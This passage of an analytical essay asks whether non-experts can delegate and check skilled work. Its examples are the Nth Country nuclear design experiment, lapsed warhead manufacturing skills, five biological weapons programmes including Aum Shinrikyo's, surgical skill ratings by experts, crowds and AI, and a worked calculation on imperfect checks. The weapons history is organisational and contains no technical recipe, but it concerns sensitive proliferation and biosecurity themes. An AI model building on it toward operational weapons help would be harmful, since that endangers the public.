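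The organisers took unusual care not to pass on knowledge by accident. They insisted on written communication so that nobody could give away a secret with a surprised expression. The staff answered exactly what the physicists asked and volunteered nothing. Dobson and colleagues compare them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that a road goes to Boston but does not mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The physicists felt that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem, as it had been for Collins's laser builders.

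The experiment was harder than real delegation in one respect, because real technicians usually try to help, but it was much easier in others. It is fairly good evidence that capable people can learn enough from the literature to specify a great deal of technical work to experts. James Frank, who edited the reports, did not think just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory selected its researchers strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

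Whether their design would have worked is also uncertain. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that the censors removed nearly everything that would settle the matter. The surviving parts of Livermore's own review are unfavourable. The reviewers did more detailed calculations, which disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted". The best evidence for the design is Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank told him it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

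Wellerstein said that nothing in the official summary implied that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work. The documents released since then weaken this point somewhat. Frank said in the official briefing that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the result a "workable" design. Neither document explains what counted as success, and the State Department may have been repeating what Livermore said.

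Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a weapon is having good reason to be confident in it. American and Soviet designers had calibrated their judgement on many nuclear tests, but the three physicists had no tests to learn from. They still believed their design was credible without one. If the reviewers were right, the physicists had learned enough to specify a plausible design but not enough to judge how far to trust it.

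The experiment also does not show what would have happened in a workshop. According to the National Security Archive, the design apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to fabricate the device. But the British also had a clear description of what they were making, and they were still solving serious production problems in the last months before their test. Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer.

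### Coordinating the specialists

In 2007, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, proposed a correction to MacKenzie and Spinardi. They had paid most attention to the designers' judgement, but a weapon depends on know-how in many specialities, and no single designer has all of it. Sims argued that coordinating the specialities is itself a skill, which he called transactional knowledge.

Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's own evidence fits this idea. Los Alamos began as something like a university physics department and became a complicated organisation in which new recruits received narrow tasks. Members of the British team had worked in many of its divisions, but there were parts of the work that none of them had seen. In the American plants, a worker who found a scratch on a component might not know whether it mattered, so the plants sent such cases to the designers. This arrangement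 works only if the worker knows that a scratch is worth reporting and the designer knows enough about production to give a sensible answer.

Transactional knowledge is a particular problem for a delegator. Even if it has the best documents from every speciality and hires a competent person in each, it still has to know that a change of supplier in one workshop could cause trouble in another, and who should be told. The specialists may not know this either if they have never worked together. The Livermore physicists needed very little of this knowledge because their support staff already belonged to a functioning laboratory.

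If Sims is right, an organisation could also lose the ability to make a weapon while keeping most of its experts. One retirement might do little harm, but reassigning everyone to different projects could do a lot, even if each person still remembered how to do their own job.

### When the work stops

MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim about uninvention is hard to test, because no major nuclear power has abandoned its weapons for two generations. There have been shorter interruptions, such as the United States' pause in nuclear testing for about three years from 1958. Older designers described its effects to MacKenzie and Spinardi. People came to trust their computer programs more, especially as some senior staff left. One designer recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, one test showed that the designers had severely underestimated the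 effects of ageing, which raised doubts about many of the weapons.

In this account, the main skill lost during the pause was knowing when to doubt the programs. Fewer people had it, though the programs were no less accurate than before. When 22 current and retired members of Los Alamos met in 1993 to discuss its future, several worried that a permanent ban would have the same effect. One predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons".

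Gusterson (2005) describes how, after the United States stopped nuclear testing, designers trained a new generation through simulated tests and tried to interpret old results from filing cabinets. He says even a decision to use a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the gradual loss of such knowledge as one of several things that could make disarmament last, along with dismantling the institutions and networks that support the weapons.

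Manufacturing skill can lapse as well. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American warheads. The government stopped making it around the end of the 1980s and needed more in the 2000s to refurbish an old warhead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

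The missing records were only part of the problem, according to Los Alamos's own account, published the same year. Engineers had re-established the process, but the new material did not always behave like the old. They eventually found that the material depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, and that modern purification was removing it. This is a clear case of what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge. Better records would not have preserved it, because the earlier workers had not known that the impurity mattered.

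Plutonium components are a larger and less conclusive case. Regular production ended in 1989 at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, and Los Alamos has since had to learn to make them. It produced a small number for one warhead from 2007. In October 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration announced that the laboratory had made the first stockpile-quality component for a newer warhead. The government was still dissatisfied with progress in August 2025, when the deputy energy secretary ordered a review of how the agency was managing production. But Los Alamos has also had to replace old equipment and adapt a 1970s building while people were working in it, so it is unclear from the delays how much of the difficulty is due to lost skill.

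## Whether hiring skilled people is enough: biological weapons programmes

The political and military leaders of the nuclear weapons programmes could not do the technical work themselves, so they hired people who could. Several governments and one religious cult tried the same approach with biological weapons. They recruited people with scientific training and gave them money and buildings, but the results were mostly disappointing.

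Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that a programme with the right information and expertise can still fail, because success depends heavily on how it organises and manages its people. Her 2014 book of the same title develops the argument by comparing five programmes: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. She and a colleague had interviewed former American and Soviet staff, from technicians to managers.

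### Why the know-how stays local

The argument starts from the fact that microorganisms are alive, so they change and are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, whereas nuclear material has predictable physical properties. Scientists therefore meet problems that no document covers, and learn to solve them by trial and error. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she gives the example of biologists who say their cells look happy but cannot explain what a happy cell looks like. Polanyi's medical students learned to recognise a disease in much the same way.

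People pass on much of this knowledge only by working together for a long time, and no one on a large project has all of it, as Sims argued about nuclear weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that know-how accumulates only where teams stay together and share their work, under managers who understand it well enough to connect the specialists. A leader who keeps reorganising the staff, or frightens them into silence, can lose the know-how even if they all remain employed.

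She also thinks this know-how does not transfer well between tasks. Experience with one organism helps little with another, so a programme that fails and switches to something apparently easier may have to start from scratch. If she is right, referred expertise is less useful here than it was to the directors of large physics projects.

Two recollections in the Hear This Idea interview suggest roughly how long skilled people take to learn weapons work. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new institute with leading virologists who had never worked on weapons. They needed about five years to learn the work, even though experienced people from another facility trained them. The American programme had no experienced people to learn from, and its veterans thought they had needed about two decades to learn enough.

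If those figures are comparable, contact with practitioners saved about 15 years, and Collins's laser study gives reason to expect such a saving. The comparison is rough, though, because one figure is the time an institute spent in training and the other is a feeling that people reported long afterwards. The American scientists also eventually managed without practitioners, as the laser's inventors had.

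Even practitioners can underestimate how much they know. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work in order, and at each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know. He changed his mind, as did former American staff. Her questions may have steered them towards her own view. Still, a leader who accepted such an expert's first answer would have got a poor estimate of whether a project was feasible.

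### Five programmes compared

*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains four reviews of the book and a reply by its author. One reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, had hoped for a table comparing all the programmes. The book's author replied that the causes interact in complicated ways, so a table might oversimplify them. The table below may do the same.

| Programme | Who directed it | Who had the skill | How teams communicated | What it achieved |
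|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About a dozen agencies, with no unified management | Experts, many of them from leading universities | Fairly freely, after an over-secretive start | Several weapons, none of which satisfied the military |
| Soviet Union | Central authorities, with political overseers in every facility | Experts | Very little, sometimes not even within a laboratory | Large stocks and a variety of weapons, but not the new generation it wanted |
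| Iraq | Saddam Hussein and his inner circle | Scientists new to weapons work, many chosen for loyalty | Little, because of secrecy and fear | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | Wouter Basson, almost unsupervised | Scientists new to weapons work | Under tight secrecy | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader | Novices with some scientific education | Within a small inner circle, with interruptions | No known casualties |

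The Soviet Union is the most striking case because it had excellent scientists and enormous resources. By her figures, it spent about $35 billion over some 60 years, while the United States spent about $700 million over 27. Yet by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved only about as much as the American one, despite a 20-year head start. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but secretly expanded its programme. It then spent two decades trying to make weapons from genetically engineered organisms and failed.

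*Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan, 2016), a book review, describes how the Soviet system wasted its scientists. They had skills their leaders lacked, but the leaders had made those skills dangerous to use. Many scientists had little chance to talk to colleagues, and KGB officers reported on their progress. Some falsified results to protect themselves or their programme. Others followed instructions even when they knew in advance that the work would fail.

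The American scientists worked in better conditions and talked routinely to one another and to academics outside the programme. The book's chapter on them is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure". They built a complete system for research, production and testing, but after nearly three decades they had no weapon that met the armed forces' needs.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of this to management above the laboratory level. Agencies disagreed about what the programme was for, reorganised it repeatedly and gave it low priority. She thinks the programme needed someone like Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the wartime atomic bomb project, who kept telling political leaders what the scientists could and could not do, and kept the project funded. Free communication among the scientists was apparently not enough without someone to explain their work to the people directing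 it.

Iraq's programme was much smaller, with about a hundred people. According to Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, it began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime wanted firm supporters of the ruling party and soon removed the professionals. In reply, the author also cites violent political interference, interruptions to the work and poor organisation. Iraq is therefore a poor test of whether skilled staff are enough, because its leaders removed many of the skilled staff they had.

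### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, is the clearest case of a leader who knew nothing about the work he ordered. He had practised acupuncture and massage before he founded the cult. He asked his followers to name the most potent poison, and after the cult's humiliation in the 1990 parliamentary election, he told them to obtain the one they named.

Much of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons comes from a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. For the project's report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that some of these leaders were in prison and on death row.

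The cult had some relevant expertise. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. But the programme worked with bacteria, not viruses, and its head had no practical experience with bacteria. A leader with no scientific training might well have thought these qualifications sufficient. At the report's launch, Danzig said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

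The team also had little chance to develop that feel. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The others expected an imminent raid and dismantled their facilities, and the biological work did not resume until 1992. The programme lost more know-how when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, according to the book. Ordinary members who staffed the production sites probably often did not know what they were making. The calutron operators at Oak Ridge had not known either, but experts had got their machines working first, and Aum had no such experts.

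The cult tested its product on mice, which showed no ill effects, correctly indicating that the product did not work. A member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no ill effects either. Cult members still released it in public places. Nobody seems to have been harmed, and the authorities did not notice the releases.

Bleek thinks the failure had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the work. The cult probably never had a harmful agent, and even if it had, several other obstacles would probably have stopped it. Since any of these problems could have caused the failure alone, nobody can say how much the lack of hands-on skill contributed.

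The cult's chemical weapons provide a little evidence that bad leadership was not the only reason its biological programme failed. The same leader, with the same money and the same fear of the police, ordered both kinds of weapon, and the chemical ones killed people. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* describes fantastical thinking and capricious leadership as obstacles in the chemical programme too. Danzig's explanation was that a suitably trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, whereas biological work requires the feel he described. But the cult's chemists may have had training that suited their task better than the biologists' did.

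### What secrecy did to the teams

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy slowed the spread of know-how inside programmes as well as to the outside world. If tacit knowledge passes through contact, keeping colleagues apart stops them from learning from each other. The Soviet authorities deliberately avoided links between facilities so that few people would understand the whole programme, and advances at one facility often did not benefit the others.

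Some of the evidence comes from changes within a single programme, which makes it more persuasive than a comparison between countries. Nolan reports that Soviet success rates improved measurably when the government let scientists communicate more openly. The early American programme had also been too secretive and suffered similar problems. However, the Soviet government relaxed its secrecy rules when it particularly wanted an innovation or more production. Those projects probably also received more money and attention, so openness may not explain all of the improvement.

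Los Alamos, however, succeeded despite strict secrecy. Montgomery credits Oppenheimer, who he says was a better manager than scientist, kept bureaucracy to a minimum and encouraged people in different parts of the project to deal with one another. Keeping a laboratory's work secret from outsiders may therefore do much less damage than restricting communication within it.

Hiding from inspectors or police makes this arrangement harder. A programme that fears discovery tends to scatter its facilities, tell its staff little and choose trusted people over skilled ones. Since 1972 every programme in a country that signed the treaty has had to operate in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards this as an advantage of the treaty because secrecy makes programmes worse at science, though many analysts regard it as a drawback because hidden programmes are harder to find.

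### How much five cases can establish

Both programmes that employed real experts produced weapons, despite waste and disappointment. Tim Weiner of The New York Times, cited in the introduction to Eden and colleagues, reported a defector's claim that the Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of one agent. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, reads the book's thesis as being about the conditions in which large-scale production is likely, not as a claim that it could never happen. The book's author similarly writes in her reply that such weapons are "not unfeasible".

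Whether a programme failed also depends on what counts as success, which Hymans complained the book never defines precisely. Its author pointed to a footnote that defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, even though their armed forces were dissatisfied, and the other three failed. But Hymans noted that South Africa's leaders had mainly wanted the means to assassinate people, and got them. Someone who delegates work with a modest goal may therefore be satisfied with staff who could not have achieved a more ambitious one.

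He also argued that the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. It did not reassure him that the same programme was still struggling to make proper battlefield weapons years later. She replied that the material was still under development and that an agent alone is not a weapon. Her distinction is fair, but it does not remove the worry that a programme can be dangerous long before its leaders get the weapons they asked for.

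It is also impossible to tell from only five cases how much of the difference in results was due to skill and how much to money or time, because the programmes rank in the same order on all three. By her figures, the Soviet Union spent the most money over the longest time, followed by the United States, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. The Soviet and American programmes had experts, the Iraqi and South African programmes had scientists without weapons experience, and Aum Shinrikyo had novices. The results follow roughly the same order.

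The evidence about management is less vulnerable to this objection, because she uses it to explain why programmes achieved so little for what they spent. The Soviet Union spent about 50 times as much as the United States but got far less than 50 times the result. Hymans was still puzzled about how the Soviet programme accomplished anything, since the book calls its structure "the complete opposite of what is required to use knowledge efficiently".

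Hymans suggested that the Soviet programme's size and fragmentation may have helped it, because its scientists could avoid some of Moscow's interference, whereas Iraqi scientists could not escape Saddam Hussein's. The author rejects this in her reply, saying that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous and that the achievements came from some facility directors and political figures who managed to overcome the system's defects. Her answer seems closer to his than she allows, since a director who can work around the system has some freedom from it.

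The records are also incomplete. Most of these programmes were secret, some of the best evidence comes from participants' recollections decades later, and outsiders still do not know exactly what went wrong at Aum. Danzig and his co-authors did not treat one group's failure as a guarantee that the next would fail. In a passage quoted by CNAS (2011), they compare the situation to Russian roulette, in which many chambers prove harmless but "some chambers are loaded".

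### New technology and the missing experts

Several writers have used these cases to criticise governments that judge a programme by its equipment and materials. Kathleen Vogel, who has worked closely with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, objects to what she calls a technological frame, which puts technical factors first and neglects the social conditions around them. According to Philip Egert, another of the reviewers, Revill and Jefferson make a related argument in their 2014 paper, that overlooking the practical difficulties distorts people's idea of the threat from new biotechnology. In August 2015 the United States submitted a paper on tacit knowledge to a meeting of the treaty's members, so the idea has had some influence on policy.

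This is compatible with Revill and Jefferson's argument that better communication is making tacit knowledge explicit, because a barrier can be higher than officials think and still be falling. It may be falling faster for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Better protocols and machines may replace some individual skills, but they do little to replace know-how spread across a team whose members are not allowed to meet.

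Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that new tools will remove the need for expertise, because they seldom automate a whole task and their users must still notice and correct errors. But the history of a past programme cannot establish how much tools it lacked would have helped. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, points out that scientists announced CRISPR, a much easier method of editing genes, when the book was nearly finished. Montgomery adds that the Soviet programme had so many other problems that its failure with genetic engineering is not a good test of the technique.

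### What hiring left for the leaders to do

Hiring experts solved part of the problem. The American and Soviet leaders needed neither laboratory skills nor a finished recipe, because their scientists could develop one over years of trial and error. None of the three programmes without experienced experts managed this. Skilled staff were probably necessary for a weapon of the kind the book defines, but they were not enough to produce one that the leaders wanted.

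The leaders still had to choose whom to hire, which is hard for someone who cannot judge the work. Iraq's regime chose people for their loyalty, and Asahara put a man trained in virology in charge of work on bacteria.

The leaders also needed honest reports on how the work was going, especially because they had no laboratory skills themselves. Threats of punishment made such reports less likely, because the staff knew what had gone wrong and had good reason to hide it. Eden points to the same pattern in Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists gave their dictators unrealistic estimates of progress.

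Leaving the experts alone did not work either. South Africa's political and military authorities gave Wouter Basson complete freedom to run his programme, and he used it to divert resources for his own gain. The book cites this case against the idea that scientists do good work when nobody interferes. The case is extreme, since a competent accountant might have caught him without knowing any biology. But an accountant could not have judged whether an honest director's slow progress was normal.

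Asahara had even less to go on when interpreting his programme's repeated failures. He could not tell whether his staff were incompetent, needed more time or had been given an impossible task. He came to suspect that American warnings about how easily terrorists could make biological weapons were a trick to make groups like his waste their efforts. Someone with laboratory experience would probably have first questioned whether the staff had the necessary skills.

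## Whether a delegator can check work it cannot do

Nobody at Aum Shinrikyo needed laboratory skills to see from the test on mice that the product did not work, because the animals stayed healthy. But a leader who took that result seriously would still have had to find out which part of the work had gone wrong, which the test did not show.

A delegator can check skilled work in three ways: by testing the outcome, by taking measurements during the work, or by having someone with a trained eye inspect it. Testing the outcome requires the least knowledge. For example, a café owner who cannot bake can cut a loaf and look at the middle, as long as she knows what good bread is like.

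A measurement can catch a fault sooner. If the delegator pushes a thermometer into the loaf before it leaves the oven, she can bake it longer if it is underdone. She doesn't have to be a baker, but she needs an accurate thermometer, and someone who understands baking must have told her that the temperature in the middle matters and what it should be.

Some faults can be seen, felt or heard only by someone with training. A bakery owner who cannot bake cannot tap the base of a loaf and tell from the sound whether it is done. She can hire a baker to inspect the loaves, but then she has to know which baker to trust.

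### When nobody knows the right answer

Collins argued that in new research even an outcome test can fail. His main example was the early search for gravitational waves. Around 1970, the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he was detecting them, but six other experiments found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors were good. But a good detector is one that gives the right answer, and they disagreed about whether there were any waves to detect.

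Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He thought it applied to experimenters as well as their equipment, because both count as competent only if they produce the proper result. In a passage reproduced by the University of Pittsburgh, he wrote, "Other indicators cannot be found."

He says scientists escape the circle by reaching an agreement, which depends partly on their careers, their interests and their opinions of one another. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans add that in novel research, the only way to choose between conflicting results is to judge the experimenters' competence. They say such judgments require collective tacit knowledge, which a delegator outside the field would not have.

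In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disputed Collins's claim that nothing within the experiment itself can break the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, lists several ways to break it. Experimenters can calibrate an instrument by checking that it detects something they already know is there. They can change the object they are studying and see whether the reading changes as expected. They can also look for the same result with a different kind of instrument, which is unlikely to produce the same error by chance.

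Weber's critics had done much of this. They sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. The critics exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They also analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method and still found no gravitational waves. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced false matches between his two detectors. He had also reported matches between recordings made four hours apart.

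Collins answered that a calibration pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and anyone can dispute whether it is a good one. In his notes on Cardiff University's website, he says that Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept the calibration. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin replies that the case is not at all typical of physics.

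Franklin seems to have the stronger argument about Weber, whose critics had several independent reasons to reject his results. But Collins is right that somebody has to judge whether the stand-in is adequate, and that takes a physicist. A delegator could still follow some of the other objections. For example, someone who knows very little physics can see that two detectors probably did not pick up the same wave four hours apart.

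A delegator can also use a form of calibration. Suppose she wants a technician to look for a contaminant in water samples. She could have somebody add the contaminant to three of ten samples, then send him all ten and see whether he picks out those three. This would test the technician and his equipment together, even if she could not operate the equipment herself. Such a test would not have settled the argument about Weber, because nobody could supply gravitational waves for it.

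Most delegated work is easier to judge than Weber's. A person who orders a known product usually knows what it should do, and Collins wrote that there was "never any doubt" about when a laser was working. The more common problem is that an outcome test comes too late or destroys the product.

### Parts that are hard to inspect

Weapons makers faced this problem with components that had to work but that nobody could try out first. MacKenzie's passages on fabrication show that measurement solved it for some checks but not others. An inspector could check the quality of machining without damaging the part or relying on the machinist's opinion, but for some bonds between parts, no adequate test left the bond intact. Small differences in how a worker set up the job could also affect the result. The makers tried several instruments for recognising when one surface had reached the condition needed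 for the next step, and found that "none equal the human eye".

When a test destroys the item, the usual solution is to test one item and use the others. This works only if the items are alike, which MacKenzie and Spinardi point out is doubtful for skilled work, because people who work partly by feel may not make exactly the same thing twice. The café owner who cuts one loaf learns more about the others if they were all baked in the same oven at the same time than if the kitchen hand kneaded and baked each one separately.

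Even a fault that anyone can see may be hard to judge. In the late 1980s, American plants asked the designers at Livermore about 150 to 200 times a month per weapon system whether a nick or scratch mattered.

The designers were presumably not machinists, but they could judge a scratch because they knew what the part had to do. Checking a piece of work can therefore take different know-how from making it. That is encouraging for a delegator, but the designers had spent years acquiring their know-how, and MacKenzie and Spinardi do not report how often the designers' judgements about scratches were right.

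### Whether a trained eye can be trusted

Surgery provides better evidence because researchers can compare experts' judgments of an operation with what happens to the patients. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The researchers then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients, according to the summary on The Incidental Economist.

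Surgeons with higher ratings had fewer complications. According to Sharma's *Better Surgeons Get Better Results*, the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons took 137 minutes over the operation, compared with 98 for the highest-rated quarter. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter were about twice as likely to need another operation (3.4% against 1.6%) and about five times as likely to die (0.26% against 0.05%).

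This is impressive for a judgement based on a single video, especially one chosen by the surgeon being rated. But each quarter contained only five surgeons, and the better surgeons may also have had more experienced teams or worked in better hospitals. The raters were themselves practising surgeons, so the result does not show that an outsider could judge skill as well.

The result may not apply to other operations. A letter to the journal, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), pointed out that gastric bypass follows a fairly standard technique and that the ratings might mean less where surgeons' approaches vary. A later study, *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, compared surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with their results in sleeve gastrectomy, another operation for obesity. The top-rated surgeons performed sleeve gastrectomy faster, but their complication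 rate was 5.7%, compared with 6.4% for the middle group and 5.5% for the bottom group. The ratings may have measured skill specific to gastric bypass, or skill may matter less in sleeve gastrectomy.

Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026), in *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, studied 164 complex robotic operations on organs such as the stomach, pancreas and liver. At least two trained experts rated each video, but their scores did not predict which patients would have complications. Longer operations did predict complications, with the odds about 52% higher for each extra hour.

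This is weaker evidence against expert ratings than the title suggests. Scores could range from 5 to 25, but most were close to 20, so there was little difference in skill for the researchers to detect. Operations with lower scores also tended to take longer, so the analysis may have removed part of the effect of skill when it adjusted for length.

Anyone can time an operation, but the time alone doesn't show a delegator how skilled the surgeon is, because a long operation may mean a slow surgeon or a very sick patient. A delegator who rewarded only speed might end up with surgeons who hurry or avoid difficult cases.

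### Ratings by laypeople

Expert surgeons have little time to rate surgical skill from videos, so researchers have tried asking members of the public to do it. Much of the early evidence was favourable. *Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022), a review of 32 studies, concluded that crowds can provide accurate, quick and cheap feedback, although in six of the studies the crowd's ratings had a questionable or insignificant correlation with experts' ratings.

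Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) had less success with a harder task in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*. They recruited 149 volunteers through a Danish patients' association and showed them five-minute videos of surgeons removing a prostate on a simulator. Some of the surgeons were experienced at this operation, some only at other robotic operations, and some had never performed robotic surgery. The volunteers received an explanation of the rating scale and the anatomy.

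Agreement among the volunteers was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 for two experienced surgeons. The volunteers' ratings separated the novices from the most experienced surgeons in only one of the three parts of the operation. Asked whether they would trust each surgeon to operate on them, the volunteers said yes for 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of the most experienced surgeons' videos. Volunteers with some education in health care agreed with the experts slightly less than the other volunteers did.

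Olsen and colleagues suggest that crowds did better in earlier studies because the tasks were simple, such as moving pegs with surgical instruments, and because the best and worst performers differed greatly in skill. A complex operation also involves planning and dealing with complications, which are harder for a layperson to see. Even the two experts in this study could not reliably distinguish surgeons in adjacent groups. However, Olsen and colleagues cite one study in which laypeople recognised differences in skill in real prostate surgery.

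A crowd's ratings can look better than they are. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023) divided eight operations to remove part of the oesophagus into 64 clips. More than 30 laypeople and two experts rated each clip from 4 to 20. Both groups' scores averaged 14.34, but the experts' scores for individual clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, and the crowd's only from 12.84 to 15.63. Averaging many opinions narrows the range, but the crowd also disagreed with the experts about which clips were better. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.18 for clips and 0.42 for whole operations.

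The experts' ratings also correlated more strongly with how much blood patients lost (-0.81) than the crowd's ratings did (-0.39). Patients tended to lose less blood in operations that were rated highly. These figures are rough because they come from only eight operations. The crowd worked faster, rating all the clips in less than two days, while the experts took three and a half months to rate those clips and the full videos.

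Practical experience does not guarantee reliable judgment either. *RAUL* (2026) reports that people watching videos of ureteroscopy, in which a surgeon passes a thin telescope into the urinary tract, could not reliably tell who was an expert. *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* describes agreement between expert raters of surgical video as only moderate. A delegator who hires one expert to inspect the work may therefore get a different answer than another expert would give.

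### Ratings by AI

An AI system that could judge surgery from video would have something like a trained eye without ever having performed surgery. In *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leading general models did well at many surgical tasks, such as recognising what a surgeon was doing, but had notable difficulty rating skill. The models included GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, so these results are weak evidence about what the best current models can do. Still, *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction* (2026) describes getting general models to score surgical performance as a continuing challenge.

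Specialised models have done better. *The Collection of a Real-World, Large-Scale Dataset for Automated Skill Evaluation* (2026) cites a system that tracks surgical instruments and predicts the surgeon's skill from their movements. It distinguished good from poor keyhole surgery with 87% accuracy. Like the early crowd studies, this test may have been fairly easy because it only required sorting performances into two categories.

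*SurgSkill-Bench* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 214 one-minute clips of trainees working on simulators. It measured how often a model ranked a clip from the better half above one from the other half, where guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.55 and 0.66 with 16 frames spaced evenly through each clip, and between 0.79 and 0.86 with 16 frames taken from moments when the picture changed.

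That is a large gain from changing which frames the models were given, and it needs confirming on new trainees. Dang and colleagues had incomplete records of who appeared in each clip, so the same person may have been in both the training and the test clips. A model could then score well partly by recognising someone's hands or equipment. The line between better and worse clips was just the middle of this collection, and nobody has shown that it separates competent surgeons from incompetent ones.

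These weaknesses are common. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a November 2025 review, found 37 studies of AI for assessing skill or training surgeons. Only about five used material from real operations, and only three tested their system at several centres or on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a score may depend on the camera angle, the equipment or the patient's build. A delegator could discover such a problem by comparing the AI's scores with patients' outcomes, as Birkmeyer and colleagues did with the surgeons' ratings.

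### What an imperfect check is worth

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the quality of the checks. Suppose a product takes ten steps, a technician does each one correctly 80% of the time, and a mistake in any step ruins the product. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

If the delegator can test only the outcome, the technician has to finish all ten steps before discovering an error, and then start again. He needs about 9.3 runs, or 93 steps, for each success. If a perfect check follows each step and he redoes any step that fails, each step takes 1.25 attempts on average, and the whole product takes 12.5 attempts.

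Suppose 80 of every 100 attempts at a step are good, and the checker passes all of them but misses a quarter of the faults. The checker then also passes 5 of the 20 bad attempts, so about 94% of the steps that pass are sound. Over ten steps, only about 55% of the products that pass every check are sound. To raise that figure to 90%, the checker could miss no more than about 4% of the faults.

| Checks after each step | Products sound before the final test | Steps per sound product, with a final test |
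|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 93 |
| Perfect | 100% | 12.5 |
| Miss a quarter of the faults | 55% | 22 |
| Guess, passing half of everything | 11% | 186 |

A mediocre checker is very useful to a delegator who has a good outcome test, because the technician needs 22 steps for each success instead of 93. The same checker is dangerous without an outcome test, as with the bonds in the weapons plants, because nearly half of the approved products would be faulty. A checker who guesses is worse than none, because the technician redoes good work as often as bad. The Danish volunteers came close to guessing when they approved about half of the videos regardless of the surgeon's experience.

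The calculation assumes that checks take no time or money, that the final test is always right, and that the technician can redo a step without damaging earlier work. A surgeon often cannot redo a step safely, nor can a baker once the loaf is in the oven. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but a technician who misunderstood a step will probably get it wrong again, and a checker who missed the fault the first time may well miss it again.

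## Whether AI guidance makes novices competent at physical tasks

An AI that could watch novices work, answer their questions and catch their mistakes would do much of what a laboratory supervisor does. Researchers disagree about how close present systems are to doing this. Most of the debate concerns biology, because governments and AI companies worry that a model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They use the term "uplift" for how much more people can do with AI help than without it.

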